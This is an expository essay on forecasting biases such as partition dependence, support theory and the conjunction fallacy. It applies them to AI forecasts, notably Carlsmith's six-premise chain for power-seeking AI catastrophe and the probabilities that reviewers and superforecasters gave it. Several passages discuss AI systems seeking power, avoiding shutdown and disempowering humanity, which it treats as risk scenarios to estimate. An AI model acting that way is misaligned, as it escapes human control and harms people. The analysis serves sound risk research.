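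The last step is to repeat the exercise with a different partition, preferably on another day. The forecaster could first ask whether governments restrict the system, then divide up the remaining futures. The two sets of shares should agree but usually won't, and the experiments explain much of the difference.

### The pull towards equal shares

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people fault trees for a car failing to start and asked how often each branch would be the cause. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems and vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems. On average, people attributed 7.8% of failures to the seventh.

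Another group saw a shorter tree, without the starting system, the ignition or vandalism. Failures from those causes now belonged under "all other problems". Going by the first group's answers, that branch should have grown to 46.8%, but the second group gave it only 14%. They moved most of the missing failures to the branches they could still see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. Experienced mechanics also raised "all other problems" by too little. In another version, Fischhoff and colleagues split one branch into two, and people judged the two together more important than the single branch.

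Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed in 2003 that people can assign equal shares to possibilities even when no list is written out. They asked some students how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the following week, and others how likely it was that the hottest day would be Sunday. These are the same event, but the first wording brings to mind two possibilities, that Sunday is hottest or that it isn't, and the second brings to mind seven, one for each day. Across several questions of this kind, 49% of the people who got the second wording answered with the equal share (one in seven for the weather), compared with 19% of those who got the first.

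Fewer than a hundred people answered those questions in that study. Ding and Feldman's *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* repeated most of it with 603 Americans recruited online. The effect mostly replicated but was weaker. The median probability for Sunday was 23.75% with the first wording and 15% with the second. When people read part of a recommendation letter and judged whether the candidate would get a job, the medians were 70% and 50%. A question about the stock market showed no reliable difference.

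The effect on choices disappeared in the repeat. In the original study, 23% of people took a risky option when the wording suggested two possibilities, and 11% did when it suggested many. In the repeat, the figures were 21% and 24%. So the wording of a list can change the probabilities people state without changing what they do. This is still a problem for forecasters, because they produce stated probabilities. The median for Sunday was 23.75% even when the wording suggested two possibilities, so most people thought of the other days without a prompt. They would find this much harder with the possible futures of AI, because nobody has a ready-made list of those.

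In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) studied the method professional analysts use, in which the analyst lists exclusive and exhaustive events and asks someone for the probability of each. They found that the answers lean systematically towards equal shares. They suggested that people start by treating all the listed events as equally likely and then adjust too little for what they know. Psychologists call the result *partition dependence*. People who knew more about the subject showed less of it, but even experts in decision analysis showed some.

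A simple linear model makes the size of the effect easier to picture. It is an illustration, and its weights don't come from the experiments. Suppose a forecaster's considered share for a scenario, the one they would give if the list had no influence, is *c*. The share they report is 70% of *c* plus 30% of an equal split between the *n* members of the list:

reported share = 0.7 × c + 0.3 × (1/n).

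| Considered share | Reported in a list of two | Reported in a list of four | Reported in a list of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 42.5% | 38.75% |
| 25% | 32.5% | 25% | 21.25% |
| 2% | 16.4% | 8.9% | 5.15% |

The model lowers any share above 1/n and raises any share below it, and in relative terms it distorts small shares most. A forecaster who thinks a catastrophe has a 2% share reports 8.9% if it is one of four scenarios, more than four times what they believe. If it is one of two, the model predicts a report of 16.4%, which is hard to believe. People probably rely less on the equal split when they are confident that something is rare. The model may still help explain why people are reluctant to give extreme probabilities to the stages of a chain.

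Whoever writes the list therefore has some control over the forecast. Suppose a respondent has a considered share of 20% for everything that could go badly after a breakthrough. If the list has one bad scenario and three good ones, the respondent reports 21.5% for the bad one. If the list splits the bad scenario into five (a war, a coup, an engineered pandemic and so on) and keeps the three good ones, the respondent reports a total of 32.75% for the five. This can happen unintentionally, because people who worry about AI tend to have thought of many ways it could go wrong and to write them all down.

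This pull usually changes the final forecast less than it changes any single share, because the forecast is a weighted average. If it had affected the forecaster in the invented example with the list of four scenarios, the probability of explosive growth given the breakthrough would have been 20.45% instead of 22.25%. The pull would distort the forecast more if the outcome were nearly certain in one rare scenario and nearly impossible in the others. Many people think about AI catastrophes in roughly this way.

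### Why describing the parts makes the whole seem likelier

The pull towards equal shares can't fully explain the results of the fault tree experiment. The shorter tree had four branches, so an equal split would have given "all other problems" 25%, and its proper share was 46.8%. Any blend of the two would fall between them, but people answered 14%. Apparently they didn't think of the missing causes, so their considered share was too low.

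Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer an account that covers this. They propose that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind, and the judged probability of A as against B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s is the support. Replacing a general description with a list of its parts, which they call unpacking, brings more evidence to mind. Unpacking A therefore raises its judged probability, and unpacking B lowers it.

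In one experiment, people estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes, and their average answer was 58%. Other people estimated the components of that category, giving 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, which adds up to 73%. The three components cover all natural causes, so the two figures should be the same.

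With only two alternatives, the formula makes the probabilities add up to 100%, because P(A, B) and P(B, A) have the same denominator. With more, the total tends to exceed 100% if people judge each scenario against "everything else", because the scenario being judged is described in full while the rest stay vague. This is why raw shares like those in the rescaling example add up to 125%. Tversky and Koehler found that the excess grows when the evidence fits several alternatives at once. For example, news that a company has trained a remarkable AI system makes it easier to imagine that the company sells the system widely, that the company keeps it for itself, or that a government steps in, so someone who considers the three separately may raise the probability of all three.

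Support theory and the pull towards equal shares lead to similar advice in many cases, but they predict opposite errors for the residual. If people lean towards equal shares, they will give too much to a residual that deserves 5% in a list of four. If they give little support to whatever the list doesn't describe, they will give the residual too little. The fault-tree results suggest that this neglect is stronger when the list leaves out something important, but forecasters can't tell from their own perspective whether theirs does.

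### Detailed stories

Adding detail to a story can't make it more probable, since each detail is one more thing that has to be true, but it often makes the story feel more probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this error the *conjunction fallacy* in 1983. In their best-known experiment, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had been concerned with discrimination and social justice. 85% of them said "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" was more probable than "Linda is a bank teller".

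Some critics think the students took the second option to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist, which would make their answer reasonable. Another of the experiments avoids that problem, because nobody saw both options. At a conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters about events in the following year. One group judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other judged the probability of that suspension *and* a Soviet invasion of Poland. The geometric mean was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, and the forecasters who read about it gave the combination more than three times the probability that the others gave to a suspension for any reason.

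Scenarios about AI are full of such reasons. "An AI system causes a blackout across several countries by 2035" sounds far-fetched to many people. It may sound likelier if a laboratory, rushing to catch up with a rival during a crisis over Taiwan, gives its newest system control over its own servers, and the system causes the blackout while trying to avoid being shut down. Yet the second version is only one of many ways the first could come true. The best-written narratives about AI give a cause, and often a month, for every step, and readers can easily become more confident in the whole story than in any single part of it.

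People who write these narratives generally know this and offer the story as one example of a broader kind of future, so the share should belong to the broader kind. A forecaster can guard against the error by assigning a share to the bare label ("governments restrict it") before reading or writing any story about how it might happen, and by being suspicious of any later increase unless the story contained a new fact.

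In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes scenario exercises on questions such as whether Quebec would secede from Canada. Political experts worked through increasingly specific ways in which each outcome could come about. This raised the probabilities they gave to the outcomes they had imagined, including unlikely ones, and their probabilities for a complete set of alternatives added up to well over 100%.

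The exercises had more effect on the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and readily see other points of view, than on the hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea. Foxes forecast better in the rest of his research, but here their willingness to take a possibility seriously, normally a strength, led them to find too many possibilities convincing at once.

Tetlock's result is a problem for the procedure above, which begins with imagining the world after the breakthrough. The forecaster can't skip that step, because the shares are conditional on the breakthrough and have to reflect what would come with it, but can spend the same time and the same number of words on each scenario, and write down what would prevent it as well as what would cause it. If detail inflates every share in about the same proportion, rescaling will correct the inflation. But writing half a page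 on a government takeover and one line on ordinary commercial sale would bias the ratio between their shares toward the takeover, and rescaling doesn't change ratios.

### Tasks and occupations in the AI Impacts surveys

The best-known effect of wording on AI forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research project that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It asked them in two ways when machines will outperform people. The question about tasks is when unaided AI will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The question about occupations is when, for any occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

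An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but the surveys have found the opposite. In 2023 the median date for occupations was 69 years later than the one for tasks. In 2022, as Sarma and colleagues report, the date for occupations was 2164, more than a century after the date for tasks.

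AI Impacts' latest survey round supersedes those figures. It was published in September 2026 and is based on answers that 1,580 researchers gave in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports a median date of 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. The gap has therefore narrowed to 56 years.

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that some participants in 2023 got the question about tasks and others got the one about occupations, so few individual researchers can have contradicted themselves. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports 2,778 participants in that round, far too many for a gap of decades to be due to chance in who got which question. A large part of the gap must come from the questions themselves.

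It is unclear why they have this effect. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation of labor requires AI to be deployed in the economy, which would take longer than developing the capability. But the definition requires only that machines *could be built*, so this explanation works only if respondents misread the question or ignored part of it. That is possible, since "automation of labor" suggests people losing their jobs. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, and think differences in definition and question format may account for part of it.

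Support theory suggests another explanation. "Every task" is abstract and brings few obstacles to mind, while "every occupation" makes people think of surgeons, judges and carpenters, any of which might resist automation. The survey encouraged this by having respondents consider particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to go, before they gave a date for all of them. Thinking of specific jobs unpacks the possibility that full automation has *not* happened, which lowers the judged probability that it has. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require varying which jobs people think about first and seeing whether their dates change.

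A forecaster who uses these surveys for P(B) has to decide how to handle two very different answers. Researchers asked about tasks put the chance at 50% by 2042, while those asked about occupations reached 50% more than half a century later. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found in 2024 that news reports have mostly used the earlier date, so a forecaster who relies on them may miss the gap. That analysis combines the two questions into a single estimate. If, for illustration, the researchers asked about occupations gave 15% by 2042, averaging this with 50% would give 32.5%. Nobody has shown that the two wordings deserve equal weight, but using one without mentioning the other gives it all the weight, which is harder to defend.

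Wording doesn't always matter this much. The latest survey had three versions of a question about how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean answer was 18.3% for the general version and 18.2% across all three. A forecaster should therefore try a second wording before assuming the first distorted the answer.

The survey has other limitations. It invited 19,874 people who had published in any of six academic venues in 2023, and about 10% responded. Researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in those venues, are probably underrepresented. The answers were 21 months old when they were published, and AI had changed a great deal in that time.

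### How well the remedies work

Repeating the exercise with several partitions reliably shows that the shares depend on the list, but what to do next is less clear. If the linear model were true, two lists would be enough to undo the bias. Suppose a forecaster reports 42.5% for a scenario in a list of four and 38.75% for the same scenario in a list of eight. The considered share is the same in both lists, so the difference of 3.75 points must come from the equal split, which fell from 25% to 12.5%. The weight on the equal split is therefore 3.75 / 12.5 = 30%, and the considered share is (42.5% − 7.5%) / 0.7 = 50%.

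*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* takes this general approach. It starts from a model that adds a person's support for an event to a prior belief that all the events are equally likely, and uses a property of the model to look for ways to reduce partition dependence. For one forecaster, though, the calculation above is sensitive to rounding. Someone who rounds the second answer to 40% gets a weight of 20% and a considered share of 47%. Most people also remember their first answer and try to match it. The correction is probably more useful for a survey, where different respondents can see different lists and rounding errors average out.

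A simple average over partitions can be less accurate than a single answer. The average of 42.5% and 38.75% is 40.6%, which is further from 50% than the first answer was. Averaging cancels errors only when they go in opposite directions. Under the same model, a forecaster with a considered share of 30% reports 36% when the scenario is one of two and 24.75% when it is one of eight, which average 30.4%. So it makes sense to choose one partition in which the scenario's equal share is clearly above the forecaster's own estimate and another in which it is clearly below. This advice comes from the model, and an experiment with real forecasters might not confirm it.

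Comparing scenarios in pairs has a similar limitation, because each pair is a list of two and its odds are pulled towards even. If the model's pull is applied to each of the three comparisons from the invented example, the shares are about 43%, 30%, 19% and 9%, almost the same as from the list of four. The advantage is that adding scenarios to the list doesn't change the odds between those already on it, so odds are most useful when the list is long.

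Shares given as ranges can still depend on the partition, as two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found when they asked people for a lower and an upper probability. This happened even though someone who has no idea could say "between 0% and 100%" and avoid the equal split.

There is better evidence for thinking in frequencies. Tversky and Koehler found that when people judge the parts of an event separately, the total exceeds their estimate for the whole by less if they judge frequencies rather than probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar effect when they asked about men in a health survey. Asked what percentage had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave the second group the higher number, even though it is part of the first. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into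 each group, only 25% did. So it is worth asking "out of 1,000 futures with the breakthrough, in how many do governments restrict the system?" However, the people who estimated the causes of car failures were also thinking in frequencies, and the missing branches still misled them.

Knowledge helps too. Besides the result from Fox and Clemen, Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that people divide money and consumption choices according to how the options are grouped, and that those with more relevant experience do this less. But experience doesn't fully protect people. Ding and Feldman cite a study in which experienced human resources professionals chose a more varied set of job applicants along whichever criterion the experimenters had used to group them. Nobody has experience of what follows an AI breakthrough that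 hasn't happened yet. An economist who knows a lot about how firms adopt new software would probably resist the influence of grouping better on that part of the question than on what a frightened government would do.

The arithmetic requires an explicit residual, but including one does little to correct people's judgment. Both the long and the short fault trees had a branch for all other problems, and people still gave it too small a share when the tree omitted important causes. Support theory predicts that listing examples under the residual would raise its share, but the same effect might make the share too high.

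A better guide to the residual is how often earlier lists have missed what happened. The forecaster can collect ten scenario reports on technology from about ten years ago and check whether each one includes a scenario that fits the world today. If three of the ten don't, a residual of 5% for the next ten years of AI is hard to defend. These judgments will be rough, and it is easy to count a vaguely worded scenario as a fit. But the resulting miss rate doesn't depend on what the forecaster was able to imagine.

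## Multiplying a chain of stages: Carlsmith's six premises

A chain needs only a conditional probability for each stage, not shares. The best-known chain in AI forecasting is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote as a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, an organization that funds work on AI risk. He put the probability of one kind of AI catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%.

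Over the next two years, reviewers and professional forecasters assigned their own probabilities to the same six premises and reached very different overall estimates. These estimates date from 2021 to 2023, so they aren't a guide to what the same people believe now, but they are worth studying because so many people answered the same six questions.

### Six premises and one product

The chain concerns what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand the world well enough to see how power over people would affect their ability to achieve those objectives.

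| Premise, in plain words | Probability given all earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
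| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good the future can be | 95% | 5.1% |

Out of 1,000 imagined futures, APS systems are feasible in 650, the first three premises all hold in 208, and 51 end in catastrophe.

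The 20% chance that premise 2 is false comes mainly from the possibility that collections of specialized systems could do most of the useful work without together amounting to an APS system. Premise 3 compares the difficulty of building an AI that never seeks power with that of building a dangerous one that still looks attractive. The first may be very hard, but Carlsmith puts the premise below even odds partly because he expects ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems. On premise 4, he expects smaller accidents to come first and give people a chance to respond. Premise 5 requires far more harm than premise 4, whose trillion-dollar threshold is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

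The hard part of assigning probabilities in a chain is to keep supposing that the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith's probability for premise 4 rises a lot once he supposes premises 2 and 3, because people are then probably building systems that are dangerous but tempting to use. A forecaster who forgot this might give premise 4 its probability without supposing the earlier premises, which on Carlsmith's numbers is at least 13.5%, the chance that the first four premises are all true. Using 13.5% instead of his 65% would cut the final product from 5.1% to 1.1%, because the forecaster would count their doubts about the first three premises twice.

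A judge could not rule on some of the six premises. Premise 4 has a dollar threshold, but premise 3 is a claim about relative difficulty and premise 6 is largely a value judgment. Carlsmith says he hasn't worded the premises precisely enough for a prediction market, and that two people who disagree about one may be interpreting it differently. He gives numbers because a phrase like "significant risk" would be even harder to debate.

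### Catastrophes outside the chain

The product is the probability that all six premises are true, but AI could seize power even if some of them are false. Carlsmith therefore calls his estimate a lower bound. For example, someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. A developer might deploy a dangerous system by accident, even though deploying it didn't look attractive. A system that lacks one of the three APS properties might still seek power. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases, raising his estimate to 6% or 7%.

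This addition covers the futures in which at least one premise is false. All six premises are true with a probability of 5.1%, so these futures have a probability of 94.9%. Adding 1.5 points to the total implies that power-seeking AI causes a catastrophe in about 1.6% of them. Stating the 1.6% openly would make the estimate easier for critics to dispute than a small upward adjustment at the end.

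Even the adjusted figure covers only part of the danger from AI. It leaves out people misusing systems that do what they are told, catastrophes from AI that doesn't seek power, and everything after 2070. It also reflects a 35% chance that nobody can build APS systems by then. If people can build them, the product is 5.1% / 65%, or 7.9%.

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, without saying which premises had changed. Small increases in several of the probabilities are enough to double the product. Raising each of the first five by about 15% of its value, so that 65% becomes 75%, 80% becomes 92% and 40% becomes 46%, gives 10.4%. If only premise 5 changed, it would have to rise from 40% to about 78% for the product to reach 10%. Carlsmith also said that his original estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations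 he had in mind.

One could try to avoid these problems by using fewer premises or estimating the outcome directly, but Carlsmith warns that this can hide how many things have to happen. For "AI takes over by 2070" to be true, someone has to be able to build the systems, someone has to deploy them, their makers have to fail to control them, and everyone else has to fail to stop them. Even his own six premises leave some conditions implicit. For example, a system that isn't yet all-powerful would have to expect to gain more by seizing power than by cooperating. Carlsmith has since written that high-level arguments for AI risk, including his own report, rarely examine that trade-off in detail.

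Carlsmith's appendix tries a chain of three premises: APS systems are feasible by 2070 (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones (35%), and the dangerous ones disempower humanity catastrophically (20%). The product is 4.55%, which he rounds to 5%. Any future that satisfies all six of the original premises also satisfies these three, so the shorter chain should give at least 5.1%. Raising the last premise to 22.6% or more would achieve this. The gap is much smaller than Carlsmith's uncertainty, but it shows how a second chain can expose an inconsistency that nobody would notice from the first alone. He doubts that the exercise removed much bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

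### Other people's numbers

Eli Lifland, a forecaster, and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviewed the report and thought its estimate was much too low. Lifland went through the six premises. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, started from the chain of three, then quickly gave probabilities for all six premises as a check.

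| Premise | Carlsmith | Lifland | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 75% | 90% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 95% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| 6. That is a catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 5.1% | 30% | 69% |

Because the total is the product of the premises' probabilities, dividing one person's probability for a premise by another's shows how much that premise contributes to the gap between their totals. Lifland's total is almost six times Carlsmith's, although they give the same probabilities for premises 1 and 6. Lifland's probability is twice Carlsmith's for premise 5 and nearly twice for premise 3, and premises 2 and 4 account for the rest of the gap. Debating when advanced AI will arrive would not help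 explain the gap, because that is the subject of premise 1, where they agree. Lifland also put the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI, including scenarios the chain doesn't cover, at 35% to 40%.

Soares's probabilities for the three-premise chain were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His total for the six-premise chain was eight points lower, and two drops account for the whole difference. He gave premise 3 a probability of 95% in the short chain but 90% in the long one, which also assumes strong incentives. He treated those incentives as certain, so assuming them can't change the probability. He also gave the last premise of the short chain 95%, while premises 4, 5 and 6 of the long chain, which together cover the same ground, multiply to 90%. Soares described both sets of numbers as rough and thought both totals too low. He took the lower total from the longer chain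 as a sign that multiplying many stages had biased even him.

On premise 5, Soares and Carlsmith disagree mainly about what follows a large but survivable disaster. Soares thinks an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage could probably kill everyone, so a disaster of intermediate size is unlikely. If one did happen, he would expect people to learn little from it. He cites the coronavirus pandemic, which he thought would not even lead governments to ban risky experiments on viruses.

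Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, and said he was already thinking of revising premise 5 to reflect a closer link between great damage and complete loss of control. But he also imagined a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people before anyone can stop it. He could readily see governments responding with research bans and threats to bomb one another's computing centers. Soares accepted that this disaster might provoke such a response, but thought an AI was unlikely to have exactly the abilities needed to cause it.

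Other people's totals were much lower. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, assigned probabilities to the premises before looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%, according to the Alignment Newsletter. He then decided his probability for premise 4 was too low and raised his total to about 4%. The philosopher David Thorstad got 0.00002%, or one in five million, mainly because he gave premise 3 a probability of 0.1% and premise 5 a probability of 0.5%. Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, at 75%, but those two small probabilities kept his total very low.

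### What has to go wrong and what has to go right

Soares also objected to the form of the argument. In Carlsmith's chain, catastrophe happens only if six things all go wrong. Someone who is moderately unsure about every stage of such a chain will get a low probability for the final outcome, whatever the subject. Soares suspected that choosing catastrophe, rather than survival, as the outcome that required every stage had largely determined the answer.

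Carlsmith had tried to guard against the effects of wording by restating the premises positively in his appendix. There, humanity avoids this catastrophe if APS systems aren't feasible, or if nobody has strong incentives to build them, and so on, for a total of about 95%. Soares pointed out that this is the same calculation turned around. He wanted to see a chain in which *survival* needs several things to go right, and offered an example:

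- humanity has at least 20 years to prepare (50%);
- the technical problem of making AI safe turns out to be fairly easy (75%);
- the researchers who build AI take the problem seriously and handle it competently (60%).

The product is 22.5%, which would leave a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares said these were not his own numbers. They show that someone could be just as moderate about each stage as Carlsmith was and reach nearly the opposite conclusion.

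Carlsmith replied that the result depends on whether humanity needs all three things, and that no one can be 100% sure that it does. Humanity might manage with only 15 years, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If humanity always survives when all three conditions hold, and has a 40% chance otherwise, then by the law of total probability its chance of survival is 22.5% + (77.5% × 40%) = 53.5%. Soares's example sets that 40% to zero, just as Carlsmith's raw product sets the chance of catastrophe to zero whenever one of his premises fails. Carlsmith thought this omission was small in his own chain, because almost any story in which AI takes over includes most of his premises. He doubted that the stories his premises miss account for more than half of the risk. If they don't, the total is at most about twice the product.

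He also argued that some outcomes do require many separate things to happen, and that nobody should object to multiplying probabilities in those cases. His example was a prediction that you will win the lottery and then, soon afterwards, get struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. In his view, forecasters need the judgment to divide an argument into as many stages as it really has, and if a single cause would make several stages likely together, they should make that cause its own stage. Soares agreed that arguments differ in this way, but still thought survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right.

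Lifland's version of the objection was that many people could make the fatal mistake. He compared the situation to a board game, in which players plan for positions from which they can expect to win. For AI, a winning position would be one in which *nobody* is going to deploy a system that takes over. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of deploying one, the chance that at least one does is about 65%. Premise 4 is about "some" deployed systems, so it covers all ten developers, but a reader may picture a single typical company and give an answer closer to 10%.

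Carlsmith agreed that such a position is important and that his report could have stressed it more. He didn't want to make it the outcome of the forecast, because a good future also requires avoiding misuse of AI, pandemics and much else that the report doesn't cover. Lifland answered that even a forecast limited to AI takeovers has to consider which situations would be stable enough to prevent one. This seems right, and it doesn't require forecasting a different outcome. The forecaster can keep Carlsmith's premises and, before assigning probabilities to premises 4 and 5, write down what would have to be true for the whole world to stay safe until 2070.

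### The superforecasters' answers

The largest test of the chain came from Good Judgment, a company that organizes superforecasters. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report and forecast the answers to its questions. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes the process. The forecasters, who included some AI experts, first wrote reviews and gave probabilities separately. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they and other superforecasters could challenge one another and revise their answers. After a last round of revisions in May 2023, the company took the median of everyone's latest answer to each question.

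| Premise | Superforecasters' median | Running product | Carlsmith's running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible by 2070 | 80% | 80% | 65% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 90% | 72% | 52% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 58% | 41.8% | 20.8% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 25% | 10.4% | 13.5% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 5% | 0.5% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is a catastrophe | 40% | 0.2% | 5.1% |

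The superforecasters' final product is about a twenty-fifth of Carlsmith's, and nearly all of the gap comes from the last two premises. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, and the two running products are still close after the fourth. Their medians imply about a 10% chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, which few people would guess from a total of 0.2%. But they thought humanity would almost certainly recover control after such a disaster, and that permanently losing control would more likely than not fall short of an existential catastrophe.

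Carlsmith regards premise 6 as largely a question of ethics, so he is less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. Someone might assign it 40% because they expect the AI systems that take over to create a good future. Keeping the superforecasters' other medians but using Carlsmith's 95% for premise 6 gives an overall probability of 0.5%, still a tenth of his estimate.

After the exercise, Carlsmith moved "somewhat" towards lower numbers, though he gave no new figure. He hadn't found the written arguments very persuasive, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future, where they have less of a track record. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less about AI than he does. But he accepted that he had to move at least a little, since higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident in his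 own view.

### Three totals from one exercise

The product of the medians is 0.2%. The superforecasters also estimated the overall probability that all six premises are true, and their median estimate was 1%, five times as high. In a separate set of questions, they gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happens, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying those two gives 2.4%.

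The last total can be higher than the others without inconsistency because it allows an extra 130 years for the catastrophe and doesn't require it to follow Carlsmith's six premises. Suppose the whole 1% falls in futures with AGI by 2070. Those futures have a probability of 40%, so 2.5% of them would end by 2070 in a catastrophe that follows the six premises. The other 3.5 percentage points of the 6% could come from later catastrophes, or from earlier ones that the premises miss. This is plausible, especially if many forecasters expected AGI to arrive only shortly before 2070.

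The definitions differ too, because an APS system has to beat the best humans only at some tasks that bring power and doesn't need the breadth of AGI. Someone can therefore give 80% to APS systems by 2070 and 40% to AGI by the same date. If every AGI would also count as an APS system, those figures imply that half of the futures with feasible APS systems by 2070 have no AGI by then. Carlsmith notes that the two answers are technically compatible, but leaves open whether the definitions differ enough to justify such a large gap.

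The 0.2% and 1% figures are for the same six premises and the same deadline, so dates and definitions can't explain the difference between them. Part of it may come from multiplying medians that belong to different people, as with the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The rest would have to come from people whose overall estimates were higher than the product of their own six numbers.

The survey asked the forecasters whether the product of their premise probabilities differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and if so in which direction. Carlsmith's post quotes the question but doesn't summarize the answers, and the two published medians aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

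Among the earlier reviewers, only Daniel Kokotajlo gave an overall risk that clearly differed from the product of his six probabilities. Those were 77%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 98%, which multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. He worried that multiplying many stages gives too low an answer, and his overall figure may also have included catastrophes outside the chain. Nearly all of the other reviewers who answered every premise gave an overall figure that matches their product, presumably because they calculated it that way, so the match is not evidence that the chain captured what they believed. To test that, a forecaster has to write down a direct estimate of the same event before multiplying the probabilities.

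## Why products of many stages mislead, and how to test for it

In August 2015 the statistician and election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He listed six stages that Trump would have to survive: the early free-for-all, a period of heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame at the party convention. He thought Trump had at best a 50% chance of surviving each stage, which gives at most about a 1.6% chance of surviving all six.

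Anyone can get a tiny probability for almost any outcome, including one that goes on to happen, by listing the stages on the way to it, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns against this error, and *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, illustrates it with Trump's win.

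By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's probabilities for the last two implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%. Probabilities of about 80% for the delegate stage and 90% for the convention would come close to the market price. Yudkowsky guesses that when Silver judged the later stages, he pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates, rather than a Trump who had already been winning for months.

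One election is weak evidence for this, since events with a 2% probability happen about one time in fifty. Correcting the combined probability of the last two stages from 25% to 75% raises Silver's total only from 1.6% to 4.7%. *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, quotes Silver's later view that 2% or 5% was too low, but that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate. To reach 12.5% with the corrected ending, he would have needed about 64% for each of the first four stages, so much of the error came before the delegate count. The traders in March also knew how comfortably Trump was winning, while a forecaster in August could only suppose that he had passed the earlier stages.

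Silver did change his mind as the stages went by. Morris (2016) reports that in early January Silver gave Trump a 12% or 13% chance. Nobody had voted yet, so at least four stages remained, and multiplying four 50% chances gives only about 6%. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes Silver's own explanation that the early forecasts didn't come from a statistical model.

Yudkowsky's diagnosis combines several errors, which need different repairs.

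### Weak conditioning

Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and nobody knows which. The chance of heads on any one flip is 50%, and the chance of ten heads in a row is also 50%, because every flip gives the same result. A careless forecaster who multiplied the ten probabilities as if the flips were independent would get 1 in 1,024.

Real stages seldom depend on each other that completely, but a weaker common cause can still do a lot of damage. Suppose six stages share a hidden factor, which is present with a probability of 50%. Each stage has a 90% chance of success if the factor is present and a 30% chance if it is absent. Taken alone, each stage has a 60% chance, and 60% multiplied by itself six times is 4.7%. The true probability that all six succeed is

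(50% × 0.9⁶) + (50% × 0.3⁶) = 26.57% + 0.04% = 26.6%.

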